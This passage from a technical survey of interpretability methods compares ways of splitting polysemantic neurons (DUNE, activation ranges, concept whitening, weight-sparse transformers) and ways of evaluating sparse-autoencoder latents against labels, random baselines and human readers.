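The fur weight goes entirely to the cat subunit, and the wheel weight goes entirely to the car subunit. Brightness contributes 0.6 in both groups, so the two subunits split its weight equally. The cat subunit has weights (2, 0, 1.5) and the car subunit has weights (0, 2, 1.5). DUNE divides the bias according to each subunit's average share of the weights, which is one half here, so each gets −0.5.

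| Picture | Earlier activations | Original neuron | Cat subunit | Car subunit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, bright | (2, 0, 1) | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Car, bright | (0, 2, 1) | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Cat and car, bright | (2, 2, 1) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither, bright | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither, dark | (0, 0, 0) | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The subunits always add up to the original neuron. Unlike PURE, DUNE can represent a cat and a car in the same picture. But the car subunit still has a value of 1 for a bright picture of a cat, because both subunits keep half of the brightness weight. Setting negative values to zero before adding would make the codes tidier, but the sum would no longer be exact. For example, with earlier activations of (1, 0, 0), the subunits have values of 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the original neuron's 1. Setting the negative value to zero would make the sum 1.5.

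The subunits show why the neuron is active, but the next layer still receives only their sum. This neuron's output alone doesn't indicate whether a 6 came from a cat or a car.

### Clarity and faithfulness

Bağcı and colleagues used three measures of clarity to compare DUNE with other methods on the last layer of DINOv2-B/14, which has 768 neurons. DUNE and most of the other methods produced about eight times as many units.

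*Coherence* is the average similarity between the network's own activations for the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly. *One-concept predictability* is the correlation between a unit's activations on new images and those predicted from a single concept. For the third measure, three vision-language models compared pairs of units, each shown as a grid of nine top images, and chose the more coherent grid. To assess faithfulness, the researchers measured classification accuracy and the share of the layer's variance that each method preserved.

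| Units | Coherence | One-concept predictability | Rank by model judges (of 12) | Accuracy (%) | Variance preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 9 | 84.3 | 100 |
| PCA, 192 directions | 33.0 | 14.5 | 5 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 1 | 78.3 | 57.2 |
| Ordinary SAE | 19.3 | 10.8 | 10 | 77.6 | 47.8 |
| TopK SAE | 47.6 | 26.7 | 8 | 82.2 | 88.6 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.6 | 8.1 | 12 | 84.3 | 99.97 |
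| BatchTopK SAE | 50.6 | 30.0 | 6 | 82.1 | 89.2 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 52.1 | 30.2 | 7 | 82.1 | 88.7 |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 4 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Transcoder | 35.8 | 17.2 | 11 | 79.7 | 82.2 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 2 | 84.3 | 100 |

DUNE improved coherence from 36.2 to 64.9 and one-concept predictability from 10.5 to 34.1 without losing accuracy. The five SAEs that improved on the neurons' coherence lost between 1.4 and 3.0 percentage points of accuracy, and the ordinary SAE lost 6.7. The JumpReLU SAE lost almost no accuracy, but its latents were less clear than the original neurons. DUNE's lead over the Archetypal SAE in predictability was only slightly larger than the variation between DUNE's runs.

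The model judges preferred Semi-NMF, a version of NMF that allows negative entries in the directions but not in the strengths. Its units won 78% of their comparisons and DUNE's won 67%. However, Semi-NMF preserved only 57% of the layer's variance, so many of its clear units describe a layer that differs considerably from the original.

Any division of the weights gives the correct sum, so DUNE's exactness doesn't show that it found the right concepts. When Bağcı and colleagues divided the weights at random, coherence was 35.7 and predictability 13.4, close to the original neurons' scores. PCA is also exact if it keeps all 768 directions, but those directions were less clear than the neurons. The improvement must therefore come from how DUNE groups the contributions.

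Coherence is probably the weakest of the three measures, because a method that groups images by their activations will do well on a measure that compares those same activations. In another test, the researchers clustered the layer's activations directly, much as O'Mahony and colleagues do, and used the cluster centres as directions. Coherence rose to 80.1, but predictability was only 25.7 and the model judges preferred DUNE.

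### Where DUNE does less well

DUNE's advantage in clarity is not consistent across networks. It came first with the model judges on a supervised vision transformer and a smaller version of DINOv2, but third on a larger version, where its predictability of 30.2 was below that of all four SAEs. On the image network ConvNeXtV2, DUNE raised predictability only from 18.2 for the original neurons to 18.5, while the best SAE reached 33.0. DUNE also came fourth on DINOv2-B/14 when the methods produced only four times as many units as neurons.

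Bağcı and colleagues also tried DUNE on small language models. In one test on Gemma 3 270M, a language model had to find the one passage out of five that didn't activate a unit, so random guessing would score 20%. The score was 20.3% for the original neurons, 20.8% for DUNE and 23.7–29.1% for SAEs of similar size. When a passage counted as active only above 75% of the unit's maximum, DUNE's score rose to 38.3%, but an SAE still did better, with 42.6%. Weak activations are therefore part of the problem. Most of DUNE's subunits are active to some degree on every input, and some of their activations are negative, so it is hard to say when a concept is present.

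Splitting each neuron separately also produces duplicates. If 50 neurons respond to cars, DUNE may create 50 car subunits. Bağcı and colleagues suggest removing subunits whose activations closely correlate with those of others, but the result would no longer be exact. So far they have applied the method only to linear layers and the simplest kind of convolution. Splitting one layer of DINOv2-B/14 took 26–30 hours on a single graphics processor, but the altered network took only about 17% longer to run than the original.

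Across repeated runs, DUNE's subunits were 92% similar on average, compared with 87% for the Archetypal SAE and 13–81% for the other SAEs. This comparison favours DUNE because the SAEs started from different random weights each time, while DUNE has no random start and repeated the same calculation. Its remaining variation came from small numerical differences in the clustering.

### Splitting a neuron by activation strength

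A neuron's meanings may also differ in how strongly they activate it. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that in language models, a neuron's activations for one concept roughly follow a bell curve, and that the curves for different concepts often have different centres. Their method, NeuronLens, assigns each concept a range of activations,

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ],

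where μ is the neuron's average activation for labelled examples of the concept and σ is their standard deviation. To remove the concept, it sets the neuron to zero only when its activation falls in that range.

This works if the ranges are well separated. Two concepts with the same σ need averages at least 5σ apart for their ranges not to overlap. If the averages are only 2σ apart, one concept's range contains about 69% of the other's activations, so removing one concept also removes much of the other.

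Haider and colleagues tested this by removing one topic at a time from models that classify texts. In GPT-2, with 14 topics and half the neurons of one layer selected, silencing whole neurons cut accuracy by 81 percentage points on the target topic and 15 on the others. Silencing ranges instead cut it by 78 and 1.5 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, with four news topics, both methods cut accuracy on the target topic by about 93 points. Accuracy on the other topics fell by 66 points with whole neurons and by 48 with ranges, which is still a large loss.

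Each text in these tests also belonged to only one topic, so the tests did not cover texts that combine concepts. If two concepts occur together, their effects on a neuron may add up to an activation outside both ranges, and NeuronLens would then miss them.

### Concept whitening

Training can also assign concepts to particular units. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) argue in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* that concept vectors in an ordinary network can mislead, because nothing in training keeps concepts apart. If all activations lie far from zero, for example, every concept's average points in nearly the same direction, as with the apples and sports above. Even centred activations may form a long, narrow cloud in which unrelated concepts look similar.

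Their method replaces a normalisation step in the network with

z = QᵀM(a − μ),

where a is the activation vector and μ is its average. The matrix M *whitens* the activations, which means that it gives every axis a variance of one and removes all correlation between axes. Rotating whitened activations leaves them whitened, so the rotation Q is free to serve another purpose. Training chooses it so that examples of the first concept have high values on the first axis, examples of the second on the second axis, and so on.

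Someone therefore has to supply examples of each concept, although these can come from outside the classifier's training dataset. Chen and colleagues found that a pretrained network could match its original accuracy after at most one more pass through the training data. But an axis doesn't always represent the full concept. In an early layer, the "airplane" axis responded to white or silver objects on blue backgrounds, probably because that layer can't yet recognise aeroplanes.

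Whitening also causes trouble for concepts that occur together. In the X-ray example, the marker and pneumonia have a correlation of 0.6, but the axes must be uncorrelated, so they can't both measure their concepts exactly. If the layer has two dimensions and all images with each concept serve as its examples, the best rotation gives a marker axis proportional to

c − d/3,

apart from a constant. Pneumonia then lowers the marker reading by a third as much as a marker raises it, whatever the original angle between the two directions. Concept whitening can separate directions that overlap, but if the concepts are correlated, it introduces a new mixture.

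### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers can also encourage clearer units without choosing the concepts in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI with nearly all weights set to zero. Each neuron can connect to only a few others, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many units.

After each training step, the researchers keep only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They start with all weights active and gradually reduce the fraction that are non-zero, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limit activations mildly, leaving about a quarter non-zero. An SAE, by contrast, makes activations sparse but doesn't limit the number of connections.

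The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest *circuit*, a set of units and connections that can do the task when every other unit is held at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the model was using it.

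One circuit, with only 12 units and 9 connections, determines whether the network closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. One of its neurons is active for both kinds of mark, so it shows where the string began. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, which copies information between positions in a text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

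Another circuit determines how many brackets are needed to close a list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and the size of the average represents how deeply the list is nested. Gao and colleagues used this mechanism to predict that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, which it did, even in ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit also shows that a unit can carry information in its exact value, which someone would miss by checking only whether a concept is present.

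Only some units in these circuits were monosemantic on all the training text. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things, though less than in ordinary models. Circuit size is only an indirect measure of clarity. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines the connections and finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights have an understandable role on their own, far more than in ordinary models.

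The main drawback is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, but the researchers struggled to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. They do not expect the method to produce models comparable to the most capable ones.

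They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one. They trained the two together with *bridges*, which translate activations between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect. Each bridge works like an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so the translation is again only approximate.

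### Comparing the methods

| Method | Labels needed | Faithfulness to the original network | Stability | How to edit a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vectors from top images | None | Network unchanged, but the vectors need not add up to the neuron | Depends on the images and distance threshold | Remove the direction from the layer |
| PURE | None | Network unchanged | Depends on the images and number of groups | Change the whole neuron when one group is active |
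| Channel splitting | Class labels | Exact | Depends on the labels and thresholds | Change the new channel |
| DUNE | None | Exact | 92% similarity in repeated runs | Change the subunit |
| Activation ranges | Concept labels | Network unchanged until someone edits it | Depends on the labelled examples | Change the neuron within one range |
| Sparse autoencoders | None | Approximate | 13–87% similarity between seeds | Change the latent |
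| Concept whitening | Concept examples | Further training changes the network | Labels fix which concept each axis should represent | Change the axis |
| Weight-sparse training | None | Exact for the new network, approximate for an existing one | Each training run produces a new network | Change the unit or its weights |

Bağcı and colleagues call O'Mahony's concept vectors "virtual" and say that feature visualisation and steering don't apply to them directly. That seems too strict, since O'Mahony and colleagues did visualise their vectors, and P-ClArC can remove any direction from a layer. PURE fits the description better, because its virtual neurons have no weights or directions of their own. DUNE's subunits can be edited separately, and its designers did so to remove objects from image captions.

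For a skin-lesion classifier already in use, DUNE would have the advantage of leaving every diagnosis unchanged until someone edits a subunit. But if the classifier spreads its signal for coloured patches over 200 neurons, someone may have to find and switch off 200 patch subunits. An SAE could represent the same signal with a single latent, but with some loss of accuracy.

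## Tests against annotated concepts and random baselines

The model judges in the DUNE comparison were given only each unit's top images, so they could assess only half of semantic clarity. If people have already labelled a dataset, a program can check a unit against the labels across all of its images.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced this kind of check for image networks in *Network Dissection* (2017). They merged several datasets into Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels mark the pixels where a concept appears.

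For each channel, the researchers found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. They enlarged the channel's activation grid to the size of the image and took the pixels above the threshold as its active region M. They then compared M with the labelled region L of each concept by *intersection over union*,

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|,

where both pixel counts are totals over the dataset. A channel is a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

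This threshold is low. If the active region and the concept each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough, so 92% of the active region can lie on something else. A polysemantic channel can therefore pass, and its other meanings don't affect the score because only the best match counts. Common concepts, however, may be impossible to match. If a channel's active region covers 0.5% of the pixels and a colour covers 20%, their IoU can't exceed 0.025. The detectors shown among the first examples on Bau and colleagues' project website have IoUs between 0.09 and 0.29.

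The labels also depend on Broden's vocabulary, so a channel that responds perfectly to a concept missing from Broden gets a low score. In the last convolutional layer of the classifier AlexNet, people could interpret 194 of 256 channels. For these channels, raters accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of human-written labels. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden had few suitable words for simple patterns.

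Bau and colleagues also applied a random rotation to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This supports the expectation that training aligns some concepts with neurons in ReLU layers. But if the next layer undoes the rotation, the network's outputs and a ridge probe's predictions stay the same, so the clarity of a layer's units can change greatly without changing the network's decisions.

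### Matching groups of latents to labels

Network Dissection looks for one unit per concept, which is too strict if a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has split a concept across several latents. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) instead matched each concept to a small group of latents. They used two labelled datasets, CUB (bird photographs with 312 attributes, such as bill shape) and COCO (everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object). They trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on the activations of CLIP and DINOv2.

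The method treats a latent as active whenever its value is above zero. It measures the two halves of semantic clarity as precision P (the share of active images that have the concept) and recall R (the share of images with the concept that activate the latent). The F-score combines them:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R).

F₁ gives precision and recall equal weight, while F₀.₅ favours precision. The matching procedure, *fully-binary matching pursuit* (FBMP), adds latents to a group one at a time. At each step it picks the latent that best fits the images that contain the concept but that the group doesn't yet cover. A group counts as active if at least one of its latents is active. It stops when adding another latent wouldn't improve the group's F₁ or the group reaches a maximum size, usually three.

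For example, suppose 100 images show a bird with a striped belly, and an SAE has these three latents:

| Latent | Active, striped belly | Active, no striped belly | F₁ | F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine streaks on the belly | 60 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Bold bars on the belly | 40 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Stripes anywhere on the bird | 100 | 60 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The latents for streaks and bars cover different images. With F₀.₅, FBMP picks the streaks latent first, which leaves 40 striped bellies uncovered. On those images the bars latent scores 0.83 and the latent for stripes anywhere scores 0.29, so FBMP adds the bars latent. Together, the two latents cover all 100 striped bellies and 10 other images, for an F₁ of 0.95. No other latent can improve this, so the procedure stops.

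If FBMP used F₁ to choose latents, it would start with the latent for stripes anywhere. That latent already covers every striped belly, so the procedure would stop at 0.77. In the experiments, groups also matched the labels better than single latents, and choosing latents by F₀.₅ usually worked best.

Klotz and colleagues motivate the method with a different kind of split, in which one latent responds to stripes and another to the belly. Recognising a striped belly from these two latents requires both to be active, but FBMP's group is active if either is, so a plain belly would count as a striped one.

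A match can also fail because labels are missing. The latents for striped breasts retrieved some images that show stripes but lack the label. Conversely, a latent can match a label for the wrong reason. One latent matched to "sports ball" was most active for four pictures of tennis, one of which showed no ball.

### Changing one attribute at a time

To find matches of this second kind, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in one attribute. For *synCUB*, an image generator changed one feature of a bird, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, and kept its pose and the background the same. For *synCOCO*, the generator removed one kind of object from a scene. After filtering, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs remained. People checked every scene pair, but only the bird pairs that a classifier had flagged. A later check suggests that about 10% of the unflagged bird pairs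 are faulty.

The *TAPAScore* (targeted attribute perturbation alignment score) measures whether the matched latents respond to the change. Suppose the group for "spotted breast" switches on in 60% of the pairs that add spots and switches off in 5%, for an average change of 0.55. If the group for "plain breast" switches off in 40% of the same pairs and on in 10%, its average change is −0.30. The TAPAScore is the first change minus the second, or 0.85. The highest possible score is 2 for synCUB and 1 for synCOCO, which has no added objects.

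The researchers then tested whether different scores distinguish a trained SAE from one with random weights. The TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for the untrained SAE, and the matching score dropped clearly. The monosemanticity score measures how similar a latent's activating images are, and its designers had validated it with people. It barely differed between the two SAEs. A score for how well the SAE preserves similarities between images was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained one.

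Untrained SAEs also matched the labels better as they grew, because a larger dictionary offers more latents that fit a label by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained SAE's score at each size. For CLIP, the effects of adding latents were as follows:

| SAE | Birds: match with labels | Birds: response to edits | Scenes: match with labels | Scenes: response to edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
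| TopK | Rises up to 2,048 latents | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Rises, then levels off | Falls beyond 512–1,024 |
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Follows the match | Rises, then levels off | Falls beyond 512–1,024 |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows the match | Rises, then levels off | Rises up to 2,048 |
| JumpReLU | Mostly rises up to 4,096 | Roughly stable | Rises, then levels off | Falls at 4,096 |

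In four of the eight cases, larger dictionaries matched the labels better or equally well but responded less reliably when the attribute itself changed. This is probably because searching more latents turns up more that track the concept's usual surroundings, as the tennis latent does. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but the best size depends on the network and the type of SAE. The declines were milder with DINOv2, and for birds the Matryoshka SAE responded best at the largest sizes.

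The edits also affected latents that should not have changed. In 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes, a group of latents matched to an unedited attribute switched on or off. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but 21% is high for anyone who wants to read a bird's attributes from its latents. Faulty edits may explain some of these changes.

A perfect TAPAScore, like an accurate probe, would not show that the network uses the concept. If someone retrained the last layer of the skin-lesion classifier to ignore coloured patches, a latent in an earlier layer could still respond to every patch. Agreement with labels can show that a latent is a good indicator of a concept, but not that an explanation based on the latent describes the network's decisions better than another explanation.

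### Sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts

An SAE with random weights throughout is easy to beat. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set a harder test by fixing only one part at random values and training the rest. They used three such baselines:

- In the *frozen decoder*, each latent's direction in the dictionary stays random, but the encoder can learn when the latent should be active.
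- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- In the *frozen encoder*, the direction to which each latent responds stays random. Training sets only the threshold and the decoder.

The researchers trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens and 73,728 latents per dictionary. They compared them on four tasks. *Reconstruction* measures the share of the activations' variance that the SAE preserves. *Sparse probing* tests how well a probe can detect a concept, such as a text's sentiment, from only the one or five latents that differ most between examples with and without it. *Causal editing* replaces some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model then outputs Japan as Paris's country but still outputs French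 as its language. *Autointerpretability* has one language model describe a latent and tests whether another can use the description to tell which texts activate it.

For BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents per token, the averages over three seeds were:

| SAE | Reconstruction | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
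| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues varied the number of active latents, using one seed. On probing with one latent, the baselines' scores differed from those of the trained SAEs by 0.001 to 0.07. On autointerpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90.

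The number of latents probably explains much of the probing result. Among 73,728 random latents, a few will happen to be more active for positive reviews than for negative ones, and the test picks the best one. The trained SAE's accuracy of 0.72 is 0.22 higher than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The frozen encoder, whose latents respond to random directions, improves on guessing by 0.14, about three-fifths as much. If a paper reports only the 0.72, readers can't tell how much of it comes from learning rather than from choosing among so many latents.

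Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines "match" trained SAEs. In repeated runs on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, in 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and in 20 of 30 for causal editing. Some probing gaps were above 0.1, and one baseline with a frozen decoder failed to learn anything.

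The baselines are also only partly random. Probing and autointerpretability depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and both frozen-decoder baselines have a trained encoder. The frozen encoder is the relevant comparison for these two metrics, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 in autointerpretability. The soft-frozen decoder can also learn something about directions, since a cosine of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by 37 degrees. If a latent starts at a random direction r, and a concept has a direction c orthogonal to r, the latent can move to 0.8r + 0.6c, which has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept.

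In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When the directions were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other SAEs 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions were also competitive.

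Korznikov and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a new SAE should train the three baselines on the same data, repeat the runs with several seeds, and report the gap for each task. Comparison with these baselines would also be a useful test for the TAPAScore, since Klotz and colleagues compared their trained SAEs only with random activations and an entirely untrained SAE. These comparisons don't test whether a trained SAE detects concepts better than a probe on the original activations.

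### Do the scores agree with one another?

If different scores all measured clarity, an SAE that does well on one should usually do well on the others. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this on 27 SAEs, covering three SAE types, three image networks and three datasets.

One measure is an *autointerpretability score*, adapted from language models to images. A program divides each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and a captioning model describes each square. A language model reads the descriptions for five images that strongly activate a latent, along with the activation in each square, and suggests a concept. It then reads the descriptions for ten other images, five that strongly activate the latent and five chosen at random, and predicts the activation in each square. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

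Averaged over latents, the scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Shuffling the descriptions reduced the score of one SAE from 0.35 to about zero, so the score depends on what the squares contain. In a survey with 16 participants, the language model's scores for 14 images had a correlation of 0.62 with the participants' scores. But a low score doesn't always mean that a latent is unclear, because the captioning model may not have mentioned what the latent responds to.

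Most pairs of scores were at most moderately correlated. The monosemanticity and autointerpretability scores did not correlate strongly with each other, or with reconstruction or sparsity. Only three pairs had a correlation beyond ±0.6, and two of those had the opposite sign from the one expected. For example, the sparser SAEs had more similar dictionary directions, although under the usual theory of SAEs, sparse activations and nearly orthogonal directions should go together.

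The correlations may reflect differences between the three types of SAE more than the scores themselves. In the ordinary SAEs, half of all latents were active at a time, and the average autointerpretability score was 0.26. The figures were 20% and 0.08 for the TopK SAEs, and 0.8% and 0.35 for the Matching Pursuit SAEs, so the type with the most active latents had the second-highest score. With only three types, any difference between them can create or hide a correlation.

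The ordinary SAEs also had oddly uniform scores for the similarity of dictionary directions, at 0.3146 on all three datasets with DINOv2 and 0.2111 on all three with both other networks. Training on different images should have produced different values. Most likely, the directions barely moved from the same random start, which would make these SAEs close to Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoders. Even so, their latents had higher autointerpretability scores than those of the TopK SAEs.

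The study still gives good reason not to rely on a single score, because an SAE chosen for its reconstruction or sparsity may not have latents that a person can describe.

### Latents that account for most of the activation

An average over latents can also hide problems, because a few latents account for much of the activation. Suppose an SAE has 100 latents, and ten of them account for half of the total activation. If those ten score 50% on a clarity test and the other 90 score 70%, the ordinary average is 68%, but the average weighted by activation is 60%.

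In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) make this criticism and also object to how autointerpretability tests check descriptions. If a latent is active for 0.01% of tokens, a random sample may contain no examples that activate it, and a description can then get full marks if the prediction is always "inactive". Tests of predicted activation strength often divide the range up to a latent's maximum into ten equal parts, so one extreme value can push nearly all the others into the lowest part.

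Their alternative, *DAME* (dominance-aware monosemanticity evaluation), ranks latents by dominance, the average share of the total activation that a latent supplies, and samples latents from each quarter of the ranking. For each sampled latent, a language model reads the latent's description and three texts with low, medium and high activation, then tries to order the texts by activation. The score is the share of questions on which the model gets the order exactly right, so random guessing would score about 17%.

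To check the method, Zhang and Wang wrote false descriptions for 80 artificial latents by swapping medium and high activation. DAME scored the correct description higher than the false one for all 80. A test based on ten equal parts did so for 67, and tests of whether the latent is active did so for at most 22.

Zhang and Wang also applied DAME to language-model SAEs. The most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. This difference was small but appeared in about two-thirds of the SAEs. It was clearest for BatchTopK and TopK, and not significant for JumpReLU. In a typical SAE, the dominant latents had about 1.6 times as many near-duplicates per latent as the average.

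In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent responded to "the" and a near-duplicate responded to possessives such as "whose". They were rarely active together, so their examples suggest two separate concepts. But their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations changed its output in nearly the same way. Naming the latents after their examples would miss this similarity.

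DAME ranks latents by the size of their activation, which is not the same as their influence on the output. Zhang and Wang also propose five requirements for a good dictionary: each latent has one concept, each concept has one latent, the latents cover all the relevant concepts, no latent is dead, and few latents are active at once. They describe these as necessary but not sufficient for causal uses, because later layers may not use a latent.

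### Concepts and latents as sets of inputs

FBMP, DAME and Network Dissection all compare the inputs that activate a unit with the inputs that fit a concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, turn this comparison into a theory. They define a concept as a set C of activation vectors, those of the inputs that have it, and a latent as the set N of vectors for which it is active. Several latents together define the set θ of vectors for which all of them are active. The theory distinguishes three levels of success:

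- *Detection* requires θ to contain all of C, though it may contain other inputs too.
- *Separation* requires θ to contain all of C and nothing else in the data.
- *Approximation* requires θ to match C closely even in parts of the activation space where there are no data, which matters for new kinds of input.

A latent with a ReLU is active on one side of a flat boundary. One latent can therefore separate a concept only if a flat boundary can put all of C on one side and everything else on the other. Several latents can separate it if no other input lies in the *convex hull* of C, the smallest region that contains C and every straight line between its points. (The exact theorem also excludes other inputs that come arbitrarily close to the hull.)

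Suppose stripes, wheels and fur have values of 1, 2 and 3 along a direction. No single latent can isolate wheels, because they lie between the other two. But one latent can activate above 1.5, for wheels and fur, and another below 2.5, for stripes and wheels. Both latents are polysemantic, but only wheels activate both. As with NMF's directions for cats and cars, a combination of units can be clear even if it includes polysemantic ones.

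Suppose fine streaks on a belly give a reading of 1, a plain belly 2 and bold bars 3. The hull of "striped belly" runs from 1 to 3 and includes the plain belly, so no set of latents that must all be active can separate striped bellies from plain ones. FBMP can, because it needs only one of its latents to be active. But it can't combine the two latents for wheels, since at least one of them is active for every image. A low matching score may therefore mean only that the method combined latents in the wrong way.

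Zhang and colleagues found that combining latents often helped. For pictures of tench in a set of ten image classes, five ReLU latents reached an F₁ of 0.77, compared with 0.45 for the best single latent. For 13 of 15 concepts in images and reviews, the best ReLU result used several latents. But when they also considered TopK SAEs, a single TopK latent gave the best result for 12 of the 15. Competition between latents gives a TopK latent's active region more than one boundary, so a single latent can separate more complicated concepts.

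The theory also explains why searching for the best latent for a concept can produce different pairings from searching for the best concept for a latent. Suppose a dataset has 100 dogs, ten of them beagles, and one latent is active for every dog. That latent may be the best available match for "beagle" even though its best label is "dog".

Zhang and colleagues found many such mismatches in 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they considered the latents that were active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter, and chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall. The tokens that activated the chosen latent closely matched those starting with the letter in only 5% of cases. The latent for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so "a b near the start" would be a better description. A rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F₁ of only 0.55 on the model's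 whole vocabulary. A label found by searching for a concept can therefore look accurate in a test but still mislead readers who use it to predict when the latent will be active.

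## Experiments with human and simulated readers

A label that fits a unit well on a benchmark may still be of little help to readers, so some researchers have tested explanations on them. Most of these studies test whether people can see what a unit's examples have in common. A few test simulatability, which is how well a reader with an explanation predicts the network's outputs on new inputs. A unit whose examples clearly have something in common can still be useless for predicting outputs, for instance because the network barely relies on it.

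### Neurons and dictionary directions

The most direct comparison is *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024; revised journal version, 2026). It reports three online psychophysics experiments, which measure how people perceive controlled sets of images. Of the 481 people recruited, 392 passed the checks for attention and speed.

Each participant completed 40 trials, each with a different unit, and the units were either all neurons or all dictionary directions. In each trial, the nine images on the right of the screen activated the unit strongly, and the nine on the left did not. The participant then chose which of two new images shared a visual pattern with those on the right, so guessing would be right half the time.

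The researchers tested 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, spread over 43 layers of ResNet50 and 11 layers of VGG16. For each neuron, they learned ten directions with CRAFT's non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and kept the one that was active most often. If they had chosen at random, they might have kept a direction that captured only noise, and choosing the most important direction would have favoured the learned directions.

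In the first experiment, participants could sometimes find the answer without understanding the unit. If the images on the left showed monkeys and one of the new images was a monkey, participants could choose the other without knowing what the images on the right had in common. For the other two experiments, the researchers therefore looked for left-hand images from the same categories as those on the right, or from closely related ones.

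| Experiment | Network | Categories matched | Participants | Correct with neurons | Correct with directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | No | 133 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | Yes | 130 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | Yes | 129 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. Accuracy for directions also rose with layer depth (correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16), but accuracy for neurons did not rise significantly. A clear direction would be a poor substitute for a neuron if the network didn't use it, so Colin and colleagues estimated how much each unit affected the class score on the 300 images that activated it most. The directions affected the score about as much as the neurons did in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG16.

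The results apply only to the most frequently active of each neuron's ten directions. The other nine may include rarer meanings that are harder to recognise, and explaining the whole layer requires those too. The researchers also learned a separate small dictionary for each neuron rather than one for the full layer, and didn't test sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

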